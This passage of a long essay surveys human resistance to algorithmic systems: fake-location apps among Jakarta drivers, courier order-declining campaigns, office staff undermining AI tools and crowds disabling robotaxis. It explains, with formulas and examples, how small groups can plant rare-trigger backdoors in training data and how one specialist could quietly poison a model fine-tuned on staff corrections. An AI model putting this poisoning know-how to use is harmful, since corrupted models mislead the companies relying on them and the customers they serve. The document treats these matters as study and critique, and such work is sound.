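In Italy, experienced riders for the Spanish delivery company Glovo had first choice of shifts, so newcomers paid for unofficial apps that booked jobs for them. About a dozen riders in the town of Rieti lost their incomes as a result, union leaders said in The Star's *The delivery apps making gig work a ‘digital wild west’* (2022). A spokesman for the Italian union UILTuCS told Daily Sabah that the apps were "pitting low-paid workers against one another".

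### False locations in Jakarta

Indonesian motorbike drivers have built a market in unauthorised apps, which they call *tuyul*, after a childlike spirit that steals money for its master. Rida Qadri, who studied the drivers as a researcher at MIT, described the apps in a 2021 article for Vice, which the blog post *This Seems Like Enlightened Self Interest* (2021) quotes at length. Outside a busy McDonald's in Jakarta, a dozen or so drivers would edge towards the middle of the car park, hoping that the software would detect how close they were. Many more sat in the shade nearby while an app sent Gojek a false location in the middle of the car park. Some of these location apps had more than 500,000 downloads.

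Other *tuyul* enlarged the text on the screen or accepted jobs automatically. The apps grew out of informal technical support. When Gojek launched its app in 2015, drivers who were good with phones helped those who weren't, and some went on to sell software. Buyers could not tell beforehand whether an app would work or how soon Gojek would block it.

Some drivers changed which jobs the software sent them without using a special app. A Jakarta driver named Kejo told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that his account kept sending him food deliveries, which he found hard to keep up with in the rainy season. He rejected every food order and accepted only passengers. After about a week without work, the system began to send him passengers. Drivers call this "account therapy", and some will take over a client's phone for a week to do it for a fee.

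False locations brought some drivers more orders or let them rest without losing status, mainly at the expense of drivers who had really gone to the car park. Customers lost little if the courier was across the street, and more if he was across town.

Both big companies tried to stop the cheating. In August 2018 Grab, Gojek's Singaporean rival, began blocking drivers until they deleted any fake-location app, according to Tempo's *Grab Indonesia Launches `Anti Tuyul` Feature*. Gojek suspended accounts and in July 2019 told The Jakarta Post (2019) that it would prosecute drivers who faked their location or created fake orders.

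Inventing a customer is stealing, which makes it a very different offence from pretending to be in a car park to get a food order that the driver still has to deliver. In February 2019 police arrested four people accused of placing fake orders on Gojek. Each had up to 30 fake accounts and could make 10 million rupiah ($678) a day, according to The Jakarta Post's *Ride-hailing app drivers caught faking orders, earning Rp 10 million per day* (2019). Kejo, working honestly in the best years, made at most 800,000 rupiah a day.

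Gojek also copied the unofficial job-accepting apps by adding its own "autobid" feature, according to an extract from Qadri's article in *Gojek Drivers Use Third-Party ‘Tuyul’ Apps to Improve Their Working Conditions*.

### Opposition or adaptation?

Most of these workers want better terms from the app and don't want to break it. They would lose a day's pay if it stopped working. Poison Fountain's operators would be glad to see language models fail, but the drivers in #DeclineNow would have had no reason to decline orders if DoorDash had offered at least $7 for each one. Levy said that the companies were always trying to shift profit away from drivers and that he wanted to shift it back, which is very close to what Hobsbawm said of the framework knitters.

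Scholars disagree about how to interpret these tricks. Kellogg and her co-authors call workers' resistance to such software "algoactivism", which suggests a movement. Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson, who studied Uber drivers in 2017, emphasize autonomy. They argue that the company tells drivers they are their own bosses but manages them closely, and that drivers guess what the system is meant to do, resist it and game it to regain some independence. In *Seeing like a driver* (2022), Qadri and D'Ignazio reject a simple opposition between drivers and the platform. They say drivers repair and reinforce the platform's picture of the city as well as resisting it.

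Most of what happened in Jakarta is better described as adaptation than as sabotage. *Algorithmized Not Atomized* (Qadri, 2023) draws on interviews in 2019 and 2020 with 30 driver communities, which have elected officers, pooled insurance and roadside shelters. Qadri found that these communities had grown out of mutual aid rather than demands on the companies. Hanging phones in trees was a way to jump the queue, and was neither opposition nor much of an adaptation. The Reagan National drivers and #DeclineNow come closest to sabotage, because they acted together, had a stated grievance and set out to make the system pay more. Only one of the 30 cases that Sigg and colleagues collected involves smashing anything, that of truck drivers who destroyed the electronic devices that logged their hours.

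Drivers who can organise mostly make their demands openly. Couriers who logged off DoorDash on 31 July 2021 demanded higher base pay and the ability to see their tips in advance, according to WNYC's *Why DoorDash Drivers Are On Strike* (2021). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that drivers struck at ten American airports on Valentine's Day 2024 for fair wages and safety. Organising has also won drivers gains that no *tuyul* app has matched. In Jakarta, drivers got a meeting with the transport ministry by threatening to strike during the 2018 Asian Games, and the ministry went on to recognise motorbike taxis. Another group persuaded Gojek to charge customers for parking at some malls and offices, where drivers had been paying for it themselves.

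Openness about prices may not be enough either. Octavia (2026) argues in *Platform workers need more than algorithmic transparency* that Indonesian regulators should look beyond how fares are calculated to the power the software gives companies over drivers' daily lives. The EU's Platform Work Directive already gives workers some rights over automated decisions.

### How a small group can steer a model

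Algorithmic collective action means coordinated changes by many people to the data they supply, made to steer what an algorithm learns or does. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group has to be. In their model a company trains on data from a whole population, and a fraction α of those people agree to alter their data in the same way. The company then learns from the mixture

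P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

where P₀ is the ordinary data and P* is the group's altered data.

Suppose the company runs a freelancing site and its model reads résumés and labels them with skills. The group wants the model to give a certain label to any résumé that contains a certain signal, such as an unusual character. Members put the character in their résumés and attach the label they want. Success, S(α), is the probability that the trained model gives that label to a random résumé once someone has added the signal. Hardt and colleagues prove that

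S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · (((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)) · ξ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the signal. Δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly ordinary résumés with the signal point to some other label. ε measures how far the company's model falls short of the best possible one.

To see what this means, take a perfect model (ε = 0) and the least favourable value of Δ, which is 1. The bound becomes

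S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ

Say the site has 100,000 freelancers and 1,000 of them join, so that α = 0.01 and (1 − α)/α = 99. If one ordinary résumé in a thousand already contains the character, then

S ≥ 1 − 99 × 0.001 = 0.901

The group is sure of at least 90% success with 1% of the population. If one ordinary résumé in a hundred contains it, then

S ≥ 1 − 99 × 0.01 = 0.01

and the guarantee is worthless. The reason is a head count. The model goes by what most résumés with the character have in common. In the first calculation 1,000 members outvote about 99 outsiders who happen to use the same character, and in the second they face 990. A weaker model helps the company a little. With ε = 0.1 the guarantee in the first calculation falls from 90% to about 88%.

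A small group can therefore succeed if its signal is rare. If nobody else uses the signal, ξ is zero and the formula guarantees success for a group of any size, although a real model needs enough examples to learn from. This fits the experiment with 250 poisoned documents, whose trigger appeared in no other documents.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 real résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to recognise ten computing skills. The signal was a rare formatting character inserted every 20 words. A group that could change both the text and the label of its résumés controlled the model's output with fewer than 125 résumés, less than 0.5% of the training set.

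Freelancers usually can't choose the labels a company trains on, so the researchers also tested a version in which only people who already had the target label added the character. In theory this is much harder, and the 90% guarantee in the example above drops to 10% if any given résumé has at least a 10% chance of carrying the label. In the experiment, the group needed about a tenth of the résumés in the target category, which was 1% of the whole set for database administrators and 5% for software developers. Even then, the model's predictions included the skill but did not reliably rank it first.

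The researchers describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial", because people are entitled to pursue their own interests through the data they share. Technically it is a backdoor like the ones in the previous section, as they more or less acknowledge. It is harmless if the label is accurate, as when a qualified web developer uses the character to make sure the software classifies her as one. But if the same character works for people who can't build a website, it harms the clients who hire them. The model also assumes that the company does little in response. A real company might strip odd characters out of résumés before training, which would cost it almost nothing.

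The theory applies only loosely to drivers, because much dispatch software follows fixed rules instead of learning from data. Kejo's account therapy is the closest match. He could retrain the system by himself because the only data that mattered was his own history of accepted jobs, so in effect his α was 1.

### Why not let the others decline?

Each courier would like the others to turn down $4 orders but, like the Nottinghamshire knitters, can't stop them from taking work that he or she refuses. The knitters could break the knitting frames, but couriers have no equivalent machines to break.

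Hardt and colleagues put the general problem in one line. If joining costs c, and an outsider still enjoys a fraction γ of the group's success, a selfish person joins only when

S(α) − c > γS(α), or S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

If outsiders get half the benefit and the burden of joining equals 20% of the benefit of full success, the group has to reach 40% success before anyone has a selfish reason to join. Past that point, it grows by itself. To get there, the group needs people who join for some other reason, or someone who pays them to join.

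Sigg and colleagues modelled #DeclineNow specifically. One order arrives each minute and takes 30 minutes to deliver, so 30 drivers are just enough. An order starts at $4. The app offers it to a random idle driver and adds 25 cents after each refusal. Members refuse until the price reaches $7, which takes 12 refusals, and outsiders accept anything. If q is the share of idle drivers who are members, an order goes to a member with probability q¹³, because it has to reach members 13 times in a row:

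0.5¹³ ≈ 0.0001, or about one order in 8,000

0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25, or one order in four

When half the idle drivers are members, outsiders take nearly every order and earn about 25 cents more on each than they otherwise would, while the members earn almost nothing that evening.

This changes when there are 30 drivers or fewer. Nobody else is waiting to take the order, so a member can keep refusing it until the price reaches $7. He makes two deliveries an hour and earns $3 more on each. After car costs of $3.60 per delivery, his income excluding tips rises from 80 cents an hour to $6.80. Drivers who don't join gain nothing, so self-interest as well as loyalty favors joining.

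Sigg and colleagues prove that the average driver gains whatever the supply of labour. The result is limited because their model assumes that customers keep ordering and that the company keeps raising its offers. More importantly, they show that who gets the gain depends on the supply of drivers. Platforms tend to have far too many drivers. One study the paper cites found 200 to 650 drivers competing for fewer than 75 jobs in a large Asian city.

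The paper's remedy is for members to work in shifts. If 80 of 100 drivers are members and they split into four equal shifts, only 20 members and the 20 outsiders are out at any time. The outsiders can carry at most two-thirds of the orders, so at least a third go to members at $7. Without shifts, the members might get the same third, but 80 of them would have to share it instead of 20.

This works in the simulations when the group is large enough, but the model spreads orders evenly over the day. Real orders cluster around dinnertime, so a courier on the 3 a.m. shift would have little to decline. The paper acknowledges that shifts also need much more coordination than pressing a button. A company can also undo them by recruiting. One member of a #DeclineNow group told the researchers that the apps' business model is to constantly bring in new people who don't know any better and accept the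 bad offers.

Acting together was easier for the airport drivers because they were all in one car park, where anyone who kept taking fares would have been conspicuous, and they gave up only a minute or two of work. Anyone who stayed logged in would also have taken the ordinary fare just before the price went up. Matching orders with nearby drivers may help couriers act together too. When Sigg and colleagues changed their model so that the app considered only the ten nearest drivers, a smaller share of drivers had to be members before joining became worthwhile.

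### Rival groups, mistakes and privacy

The early theory assumed a single group whose members all do exactly as they are told. Newer work drops both assumptions. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) examined what happens when two groups with different aims act on the same system, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) gave the first general theory for several groups trying to plant signals in one classifier. The results depend on the size of the groups and how compatible their aims are. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) concluded that groups with the same aim strengthen each other and rivals cancel each other out. For example, if 1,000 freelancers teach a model that a character means "web developer" while 1,000 others teach it that the same character means "database administrator",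 neither group has much effect.

Drivers compete with each other more often than the phrase "collective action" implies. The people who put phones in trees were also well organised, but they were acting against other drivers.

Members' mistakes can also make a campaign fail. *Sync or Sink* (2025) studied groups whose members follow instructions imperfectly, and found that a small, well-coordinated group can do better than a larger, sloppier one. This is a problem for a forum of 40,000 strangers, some of whom will misunderstand the plan or accept a $5 order because they need the rent money. Members may also not know enough to choose a good plan. To calculate the bound on success, they need a rough estimate of how rare a signal is, which a freelancer can't make without seeing other people's résumés. Hardt and colleagues suggest that members pool their data to make such estimates, which are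 more accurate in larger groups.

Companies can also train models that are harder to steer, sometimes without meaning to. Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, usually by capping each example's influence and adding random noise. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) applied the theory of collective action to models trained this way and found that the privacy protection makes it harder for a group to steer them. Workers have good reasons to want their data kept private, but when a model learns very little from each of them, they need many more people to influence it.

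## Office workers who undermine their employer's AI tools

In April 2026 the AI company Writer announced that 29% of employees, and 44% of Generation Z employees (born from about 1997 onwards), admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. News sites from South Africa to South Korea repeated the figures. Unlike the drivers, these workers have managers and salaries, and most could undermine a tool without any technical skill. But much of the behavior Writer counted is not sabotage, and some of it looks more like impatience to use AI.

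### What Writer counted

Writer (2026) and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 senior executives in the United States and seven European countries between December 2025 and January 2026. The employees worked in departments such as finance, sales and customer support. Writer included only people who already used generative AI at work, so the survey excluded anyone who refused it altogether. Employees who said they refused to use AI must have meant particular tools or tasks.

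Writer's announcement does not give the wording of the question. The closest published wording is in *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), Writer's report on the previous year's survey. A follow-up question in that survey asked people why they were "working against your company's generative AI strategy", which someone can do without making any system perform worse.

The announcement gives three examples of sabotage: entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools, and refusing to use AI. IT Pro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds opting out of AI training and ignoring company guidelines. Angelo's *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (2026) also mentions tampering with performance reviews and deliberately doing poor work to make AI look less effective, the only two of these acts that are clearly sabotage.

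Employees who paste a client's contract into a public chatbot may be reckless, but they usually want the chatbot to work, so it is hard to see them as opponents of AI. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, points out that people often turn to consumer tools because the approved ones are slower, less capable or not available yet. Similarly, 35% of employees in Writer's own 2025 survey were paying for AI tools themselves because their employer didn't provide the ones they wanted, and 27% were spending at least $25 a month.

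The 2026 figures are also hard to reconcile. According to Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools, but only 29% admitted to sabotage. At least 72 of the 1,200 employees had therefore done what Writer lists as its first example of sabotage but did not admit to sabotage. Perhaps the 29% reflects how people described themselves rather than what they did.

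### How many did poor work on purpose?

Writer's 2026 announcement does not break down the 29% by act, but the 2025 report partly breaks down that year's 31%. Of the 800 American employees it covered, 27% had entered company information into an unapproved tool, 20% were using tools their employer didn't permit, and 16% had known about an AI security leak and not reported it. It also reports that "1 out of 10 workers" were tampering with performance metrics, intentionally generating low-quality output, refusing to use AI, or refusing training.

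That sentence could mean two things. If one in ten employees did at least one of the four things, then at most 10% tampered with metrics or produced poor output, and probably fewer, since some only refused. If one in ten did each of the four, then between 10% and 20% tampered with metrics or produced poor output, depending on how many did both. Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* uses the first meaning, which seems more natural. The best estimate is therefore somewhat under 10%, or fewer than 120 people in a sample the size of the 2026 one.

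Even that may be too high, because "low-quality output" is ambiguous. Futurism took it to mean using poor AI output at work without fixing it. Some people do this in protest, but many more probably do it because they want to finish work on time.

The change from 31% to 29% means very little. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about four percentage points, and the second survey covered more countries. Nor is there good evidence that young workers are becoming more hostile. EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* compares the 44% with 41% the year before, but the text of the 2025 report gives that 41% for Millennials and Generation Z together. (A caption in the same report gives it for Generation Z alone.)

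Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) reports that Generation Z made up 20% of its whole 2026 sample. If the same was true of the employees, the 44% figure for Generation Z comes from about 240 people and has a margin of error of about six points either way. The figure for older employees would then be about 25%, so a substantial share of them also undermined their employer's AI by Writer's definition.

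Writer sells AI software to large companies and recommends "enterprise AI platforms" as part of the solution. This gives it a reason to count the use of unapproved tools as sabotage, because an employer who wants to stop employees using them will need to buy an approved one. That doesn't make Writer's figures false.

### Other evidence of resistance

The research firm Gartner warned in November 2026 that "AI sabotage" had become a business risk. *I Pretend I Can't Use AI* (Lee, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Insight, lists Gartner's three types. Some employees pretend to accept AI and to be bad at using it, while carrying on as before. Others secretly use unapproved tools. Others distort their instructions to the AI or leave out necessary data, so that the results are worse. Gartner predicts that companies will fail to recover about half of their AI spending by 2028 because of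 this resistance. The article gives no calculation behind the prediction.

A year earlier, Gartner (2025) had argued nearly the opposite. It wrote that executives often blamed workforce resistance when AI added little value, but the real problem was often that they had introduced AI too quickly, without considering their staff. It cited a July 2025 survey of 2,986 employees, 37% of whom did not use the AI available to them because their co-workers weren't using it, which is conformity rather than sabotage. Gartner may have had good reasons to change its mind, but a forecast that blames employees for half of all AI spending needs more support than a list of three types.

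Gartner's surveys suggest that lack of access is not the main reason employees use unapproved AI tools. According to CIO Dive, Gartner surveyed more than 12,000 employees and managers early in 2026, and 88% of the employees had AI from their employer but also used unapproved tools. They may find the official tools worse or just be used to something else.

Telus Health provides health services to employers. Jamie MacLennan, who runs its Asia-Pacific business, told an audience in Sydney in September 2026 that the company's research was finding "a significant number of staff" who were sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026) gives no percentage or method for this claim, though it includes precise Telus figures on anxiety and depression. MacLennan blamed employers for telling young staff, in effect, that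 AI would take their jobs. He may be right about that, but his remark is almost no evidence of how common sabotage is.

A research institute surveyed 169 union members at the customer centre of South Korea's national health insurer, and 78.1% said they tended to refuse when the company asked them to use AI. Almost 89% expected AI to eliminate their jobs. The sample is small and includes only union members at one employer, so it can't represent Korean office workers in general. More importantly, refusing to use a tool is not sabotaging it. Korea's metalworkers negotiated instead, and in November 2026 won an agreement on how employers may introduce AI.

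American workers report resistance too, though less of it. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a June 2026 Software Finder survey in which half of 1,005 employed Americans said they were actively resisting new AI tools. A retail data analyst quoted by Workplace Insight had seen teams return to manual methods or ignore the software's recommendations without a clear reason, but said that "outright sabotage is rare". He is only one witness, but the surveys also indicate that resistance is common and that deliberately making the software fail is much less so.

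### What bad prompts and false feedback can do

Many office tools run on a model that does not learn from what employees type. An employee who leaves half the facts out of a request gets a bad answer, but this does not affect the answers colleagues get. To do lasting damage to such a tool, a saboteur has to mislead the managers who decide whether to keep it. During a three-month trial of an AI assistant, for example, employees can record good drafts as failures or take longer than necessary to correct them. The managers may then cancel a tool that worked well.

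Some AI systems learn from the staff who use them. A company can fine-tune a model on its employees' corrections, or use their ratings to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less. Suppose an insurer trains a claims assistant on 2,000 corrected drafts, 50 from each of 40 claims handlers. If one handler falsifies all 50 of her drafts, 2.5% of the data is false. If her errors are scattered across ordinary car and house claims, the other handlers' correct drafts will mostly outweigh them.

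An employee can do much more harm if she is the only person who handles shipping claims. Every example of a shipping claim then comes from her, so no coworker's correct examples offset her bad ones. In Hardt and colleagues' theory of collective action, a rare signal is effective for the same reason, since few people outside the group produce examples that contain it. The specialists whose knowledge the company most wants to capture therefore have the most power to spoil its model.

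A company has some advantages over a developer who trains on web pages. It can usually see who entered each correction, compare one employee's ratings with another's, and ask a supervisor to check a sample. But a specialist in shipping claims can undermine the model without writing anything false, by describing the normal procedure accurately and leaving out the exceptions she has learned over twenty years. The model will then handle most claims correctly and a few badly, and the supervisor may not know enough to notice.

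Writer's surveys measure how many people admit to various acts, not what happened to the software, so they do not show how often workers have damaged a workplace model. They provide slightly more evidence about the harm from unapproved tools. In the 2026 survey, 67% of executives believed that their company had suffered a leak or security breach because an employee used one. This is not a count of actual breaches, but customers would be among the victims of any real leak. They would also suffer if a damaged claims assistant rejected valid claims.

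### Keeping skills and shortcuts back

Employees asked to teach an AI tool that could replace them have a reason to teach it badly or not at all. A milder conflict of interest arises whenever AI makes an employee faster. Dean Furman, who trains South African companies to use AI, told TechCentral that managers are thrilled when a two-day task takes 20 minutes, but the person doing it would rather they didn't find out. He sees this more often at companies whose leaders have a reputation for ruthlessness.

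*Are your co-workers hiding their AI skills from you* (Cawley, 2026) reports on staff who keep their prompting methods from colleagues to protect their advantage. Veblen would have counted this withholding as sabotage, but the tool still works as well as before. An employee goes further if she gives the company a false version of her method so that its system learns the wrong thing.

Fear of losing their jobs can also lead workers to exaggerate their AI skills, as McEachran (2026) describes in *Faking it*. In the Software Finder survey, 13% had pretended to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. Their employers get good work but misleading adoption figures, and the AI gets credit for work it didn't do. A company that relied on such figures might buy more of a tool its staff avoid.

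### Motives

Fear for one's job was the most common motive in Writer's 2026 survey, but most self-described saboteurs did not mention it. Of the about 348 employees who admitted to sabotage, 30% said they did not want AI to take over their job. That is roughly 104 people, or 9% of the employees surveyed. According to Angelo, 28% named security risks, 26% said AI diminished their value or creativity, and 26% blamed a badly executed company strategy. IT Pro adds that 20% said AI increased their workload. The percentages add up to more than 100, so people could evidently give several reasons.

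In 2025 the most common reason workers gave for undermining AI tools was that AI diminished their value or creativity (33%). Fear for their jobs, security problems and poor tools followed at 28% each, and only 17% said they didn't like change. Employees who expect AI to replace them are in much the same position as the Yorkshire croppers, because better terms would not remove the threat. Those who complain of bad tools or extra work are closer to the Nottinghamshire knitters, because an employer could satisfy many of them.

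Workers may have more reason to fear for their pay than for their jobs. Lichtenberg describes a study by Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, which compared 321 American occupations using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. After 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the others, but employment did not measurably fall. The measure of exposure relies on one company's product, and Anthropic's head of economics concluded that AI had not yet visibly hurt the American labour market. Still, if employers are keeping most of the gains, it is not irrational for an employee to hide a 20-minute shortcut.

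In *Why office workers are turning against AI* (2026), the journalist Brian Merchant says he thinks office workers' attitudes to AI depend mostly on power. He discusses an analysis of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. In 2019, 81% of reviews that mentioned AI were positive about it, but by 2026, 53% were negative. Directors and other leaders were the most favourable, while 98% of mentions by insurance claims adjusters were negative. Only 20% of the complaints were about being replaced, and 14% were about having to use AI tools. Merchant argues that bosses can experiment freely, whereas ordinary staff must answer for mistakes in work that AI helped to produce. People with a grievance are more likely to write reviews, so the percentages probably exaggerate the hostility, but that doesn't explain the difference between directors and claims adjusters.

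### What executives say they will do

In Writer's 2026 survey, 60% of executives said they planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77% said employees who refused to become proficient would not be considered for promotion. The survey also found that 76% considered employee sabotage a serious threat to their company's future. Executives may act less harshly than their answers suggest, and the layoff figure covers employees who can't use AI as well as those who refuse.

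Most employees seem unaware of the warning, since EMARKETER reports that only 27% thought they could lose their job for refusing to use AI. If employers make the threat more explicit, some employees will learn to use the tools, but others will pretend to use them instead of refusing openly. Pretending is harder for managers to detect and leaves the company knowing less about whether its software works.

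## Crowds and individuals who block or burn robotaxis

Robotaxis are cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver. Most of the known attacks were on cars belonging to Waymo, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns. Unlike an employee who quietly gives an AI tool bad feedback for months, someone who stops a robotaxi does it in the street, usually in view of the car's cameras. Stopping one takes no technical skill and works immediately. The motive is often harder to establish. Some attackers objected to driverless cars, while others were celebrating, protesting about something else, or possibly ill.

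### Why a driverless car is easy to stop

Developers program a driverless car to stop when its software can't tell whether moving is safe. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) explains that the software detects the objects around the car, predicts where they will go and plans a path that avoids them. If it can't do this reliably, the car slows down, pulls over if possible, stops and turns on its hazard lights. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, but the rule assumes that everyone else can get around the car, which may not be true on a narrow street or outside a fire station.

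A Waymo car also won't drive off while someone is standing close to it, so anyone can hold it in place. People can block a human driver too, but the driver might sound the horn, reverse, edge forward or lose their temper.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, discuss the freezing robot problem. If a car always gives way, pedestrians learn that they can step in front of it whenever they like, and it may hardly move on a busy street.

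A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that waiting for the car costs a pedestrian d seconds, and that she would give up C seconds to avoid a collision. If the car fails to give way with probability p, she gains by walking ahead whenever

p × C < d

When the car always gives way, a pedestrian has no reason to wait. If a collision is as bad for her as losing 100 seconds, and waiting takes two seconds, a 2% chance that the car will keep going makes waiting just as good as walking ahead.

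Soni and Fox use a model called Sequential Chicken, which repeats this choice as the two sides approach each other. On each turn, the pedestrian and the car each move one square (slow) or two squares (fast) towards the point where their paths cross. If the car has y squares left and the pedestrian has x, the value of their position at turn t is

v(y, x, t) = V[ v(y − a, x − b, t + 1) ], where a and b can each be 1 or 2

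Here a is the number of squares the car moves on this turn and b is the number the pedestrian moves. Each can go slow or fast, so four positions could come next. V is each side's expected payoff from those four positions if both choose their best mix of slow and fast. Working backwards from the crossing point gives the best strategy. Each side becomes more likely to give way as the distance shrinks, but neither is ever certain to. The small remaining risk that the car won't give way keeps the pedestrian from always pushing ahead.

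A test of the model used a small vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second and 27 volunteers, who each crossed its path 20 times. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. The volunteers behaved as if a collision were no worse than losing three seconds. This is less strange than it would be on a real road, because the vehicle was so slow and a safety passenger on board could cut the power. He had to do so three times. The volunteers responsible said they had been testing him on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard.

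A car that played this game might get through a crowd of people in a hurry, but the strategy wouldn't help much against sabotage. In the model, both sides want to get past each other quickly. A protester wants to delay the car and doesn't mind waiting, so only a serious threat of injury would move him, and no taxi company could openly program its cars to threaten people that way.

Other drivers can exploit the same caution. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) warned that aggressive drivers could "bully" self-driving cars into giving up their right of way. People in Arizona had already been doing this for some time.

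### Chandler, Arizona

Waymo began testing self-driving vans with backup drivers in Chandler, a city near Phoenix, in 2017. Police there recorded at least 21 attacks over the next two years, according to *Driverless vehicles meet with animosity*, a New York Times story in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. People slashed tyres, threw rocks and tried to run the vans off the road. One man waved a revolver at a van and its backup driver. He told police that he despised driverless cars, and mentioned the woman a self-driving Uber had killed in nearby Tempe in March 2018. *People Are Attacking Driverless Waymo Vehicles in Tempe, Too* (Stern, 2019) reports that a court gave him a year of supervised probation.

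Motives are better recorded in Chandler than in most later cases because police and reporters spoke to some of the attackers. One man, who had driven his Jeep head-on at a van until it stopped, said Waymo should test somewhere else. He and his wife said a van had nearly hit their ten-year-old son in a cul-de-sac, and she complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in a "beta test", a public trial of unfinished software. She also said her husband found it entertaining to brake hard in front of the vans, so grievance was not his only motive. City officials also heard complaints about lost jobs, but the attackers quoted in the story talked about safety and about not having been asked.

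These attacks may have disrupted Waymo's testing as well as damaged its vans. In June 2018 a man in a white PT Cruiser harassed several vans in Tempe and Chandler, swerving and making faces at them. Waymo told police it was concerned because his behaviour was making backup drivers switch to manual control. A van driven by a human provides little evidence of how well the software drives, so a few persistent harassers could have slowed the tests, though nothing suggests that this man intended to.

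Another man, who was drunk, stood in front of a van one evening and told police that he was sick of Waymo driving through his neighbourhood. The employee inside declined to press charges and said that the company preferred to stop sending vans there. The police gave the man a warning.

### Cones on bonnets

Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous San Francisco group, campaigns for walking, cycling and public transport. At Critical Mass, a mass bicycle ride, its members saw that a traffic cone placed on a driverless car had disabled it. One member said in Disconnect's *Stopping robotaxis with traffic cones* that they had been looking for a way to protest against these cars, and that cones were easy to find and made a striking picture. In July 2023 the group promoted a "Week of Cone", shortly before state regulators voted on whether Waymo and its rival Cruise, a General Motors company, could expand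 in the city.

Accounts differ on why the cones stopped the cars. A reporter from Mission Local who went out with the group wrote that the cars' software treats cones as a sign of an emergency. Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco* says that a cone on the bonnet makes the camera navigation useless. In a statement to The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*, Waymo said the activists had misunderstood how the cars operate. It also called the practice vandalism and promised to notify the police.

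Safe Street Rebel is the best-documented case of organised opposition to robotaxis, and it published its motives. It objected to cars that blocked buses and emergency services, and to companies that, in its words, "[partner] with police to record everyone all the time", according to CarExpert's *Activists' simple solution to stopping autonomous vehicles*. One organiser said that residents were "unwilling beta testers", in an NPR report carried by Connecticut Public (2023). The group also opposes the dominance of cars in general, so it would object even to robotaxis that never made a mistake.

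Safe Street Rebel also tried to limit the harm to other people. It told supporters to make sure a car was empty, according to Fortune (2023), and its own members didn't put cones on cars on bus routes. These rules made the protest easier to defend, but a car with a cone on its bonnet still stops wherever it happens to be. Some of the group's pictures show cars stuck in the middle of the street, the same problem it accused Waymo and Cruise of causing. Cruise replied that the protest risked creating congestion and got in the way of free rides for late-night workers and meals for people short of food.

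Other San Franciscans had similar complaints. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) analysed comments that residents sent to the regulator. The residents described unpredictable and illegal driving, congestion and blocked emergency vehicles, and some saw the cars as a threat to public transport. People who write to regulators are not typical of a city's residents, but their comments suggest that the group had not invented its grievances.

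The week of cones did not change the regulator's decision, and in August 2023 it allowed robotaxis to operate around the clock. Two months later, a human driver struck a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then hit her and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise did not at first fully disclose what had happened, according to a hearing summarised by Tandon and colleagues. The accident soon led Cruise to suspend its driverless service, first in San Francisco and then nationwide, and its chief executive resigned.

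### Fires in Chinatown and Los Angeles

On the evening of 10 February 2024, about a dozen people in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo car, sprayed it with paint and threw a firework inside. The car burned out while onlookers cheered. Nobody was hurt, though the street was lined with shops and crowded for Lunar New Year.

Nobody who took part in the Chinatown fire is known to have given a reason, so it is weak evidence of opposition to AI. Fortune (2024) wrote that it was hard to say whether the celebrations had got out of hand or people were acting from malice towards robotaxis. Both may be true. The crowd had fireworks because of the holiday, but many San Franciscans were already angry about robotaxis, and the crowd probably would not have cheered if someone had burned a neighbour's car.

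In June 2024 someone slashed the tyres of Waymo cars in San Francisco, and prosecutors charged one person with 17 counts of vandalism. The cars' cameras recorded every incident, according to the San Francisco District Attorney (2024). The same person allegedly attacked seven other vehicles, as the public broadcaster KQED reported, and slashed the tyres of a tow truck, which suggests this was not a campaign against robotaxis. The accused pleaded not guilty. Her lawyer described her as "in need of help and not jail", according to Latest News Todays' *San Francisco person accused of slashing tires of robotaxis*, a repost of an NBC News story. This hints at illness or some other personal crisis, although the lawyer did not name a diagnosis.

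The largest fires came in June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against raids by ICE, the federal immigration agency. Mathews (2025) reported in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* that crowds damaged at least six cars, and Ticong (2025) reported in *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests* that they burned at least five. No riders or employees were hurt, and Waymo said passengers had got out before the attacks. Analysts estimated that each car cost $150,000 to $200,000, so five would have cost $750,000 to $1 million, which is a trivial sum for Alphabet.

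Smoke from a burning electric car can also harm nearby protesters, residents and firefighters. The Los Angeles police told people to stay away because burning lithium-ion batteries release toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride.

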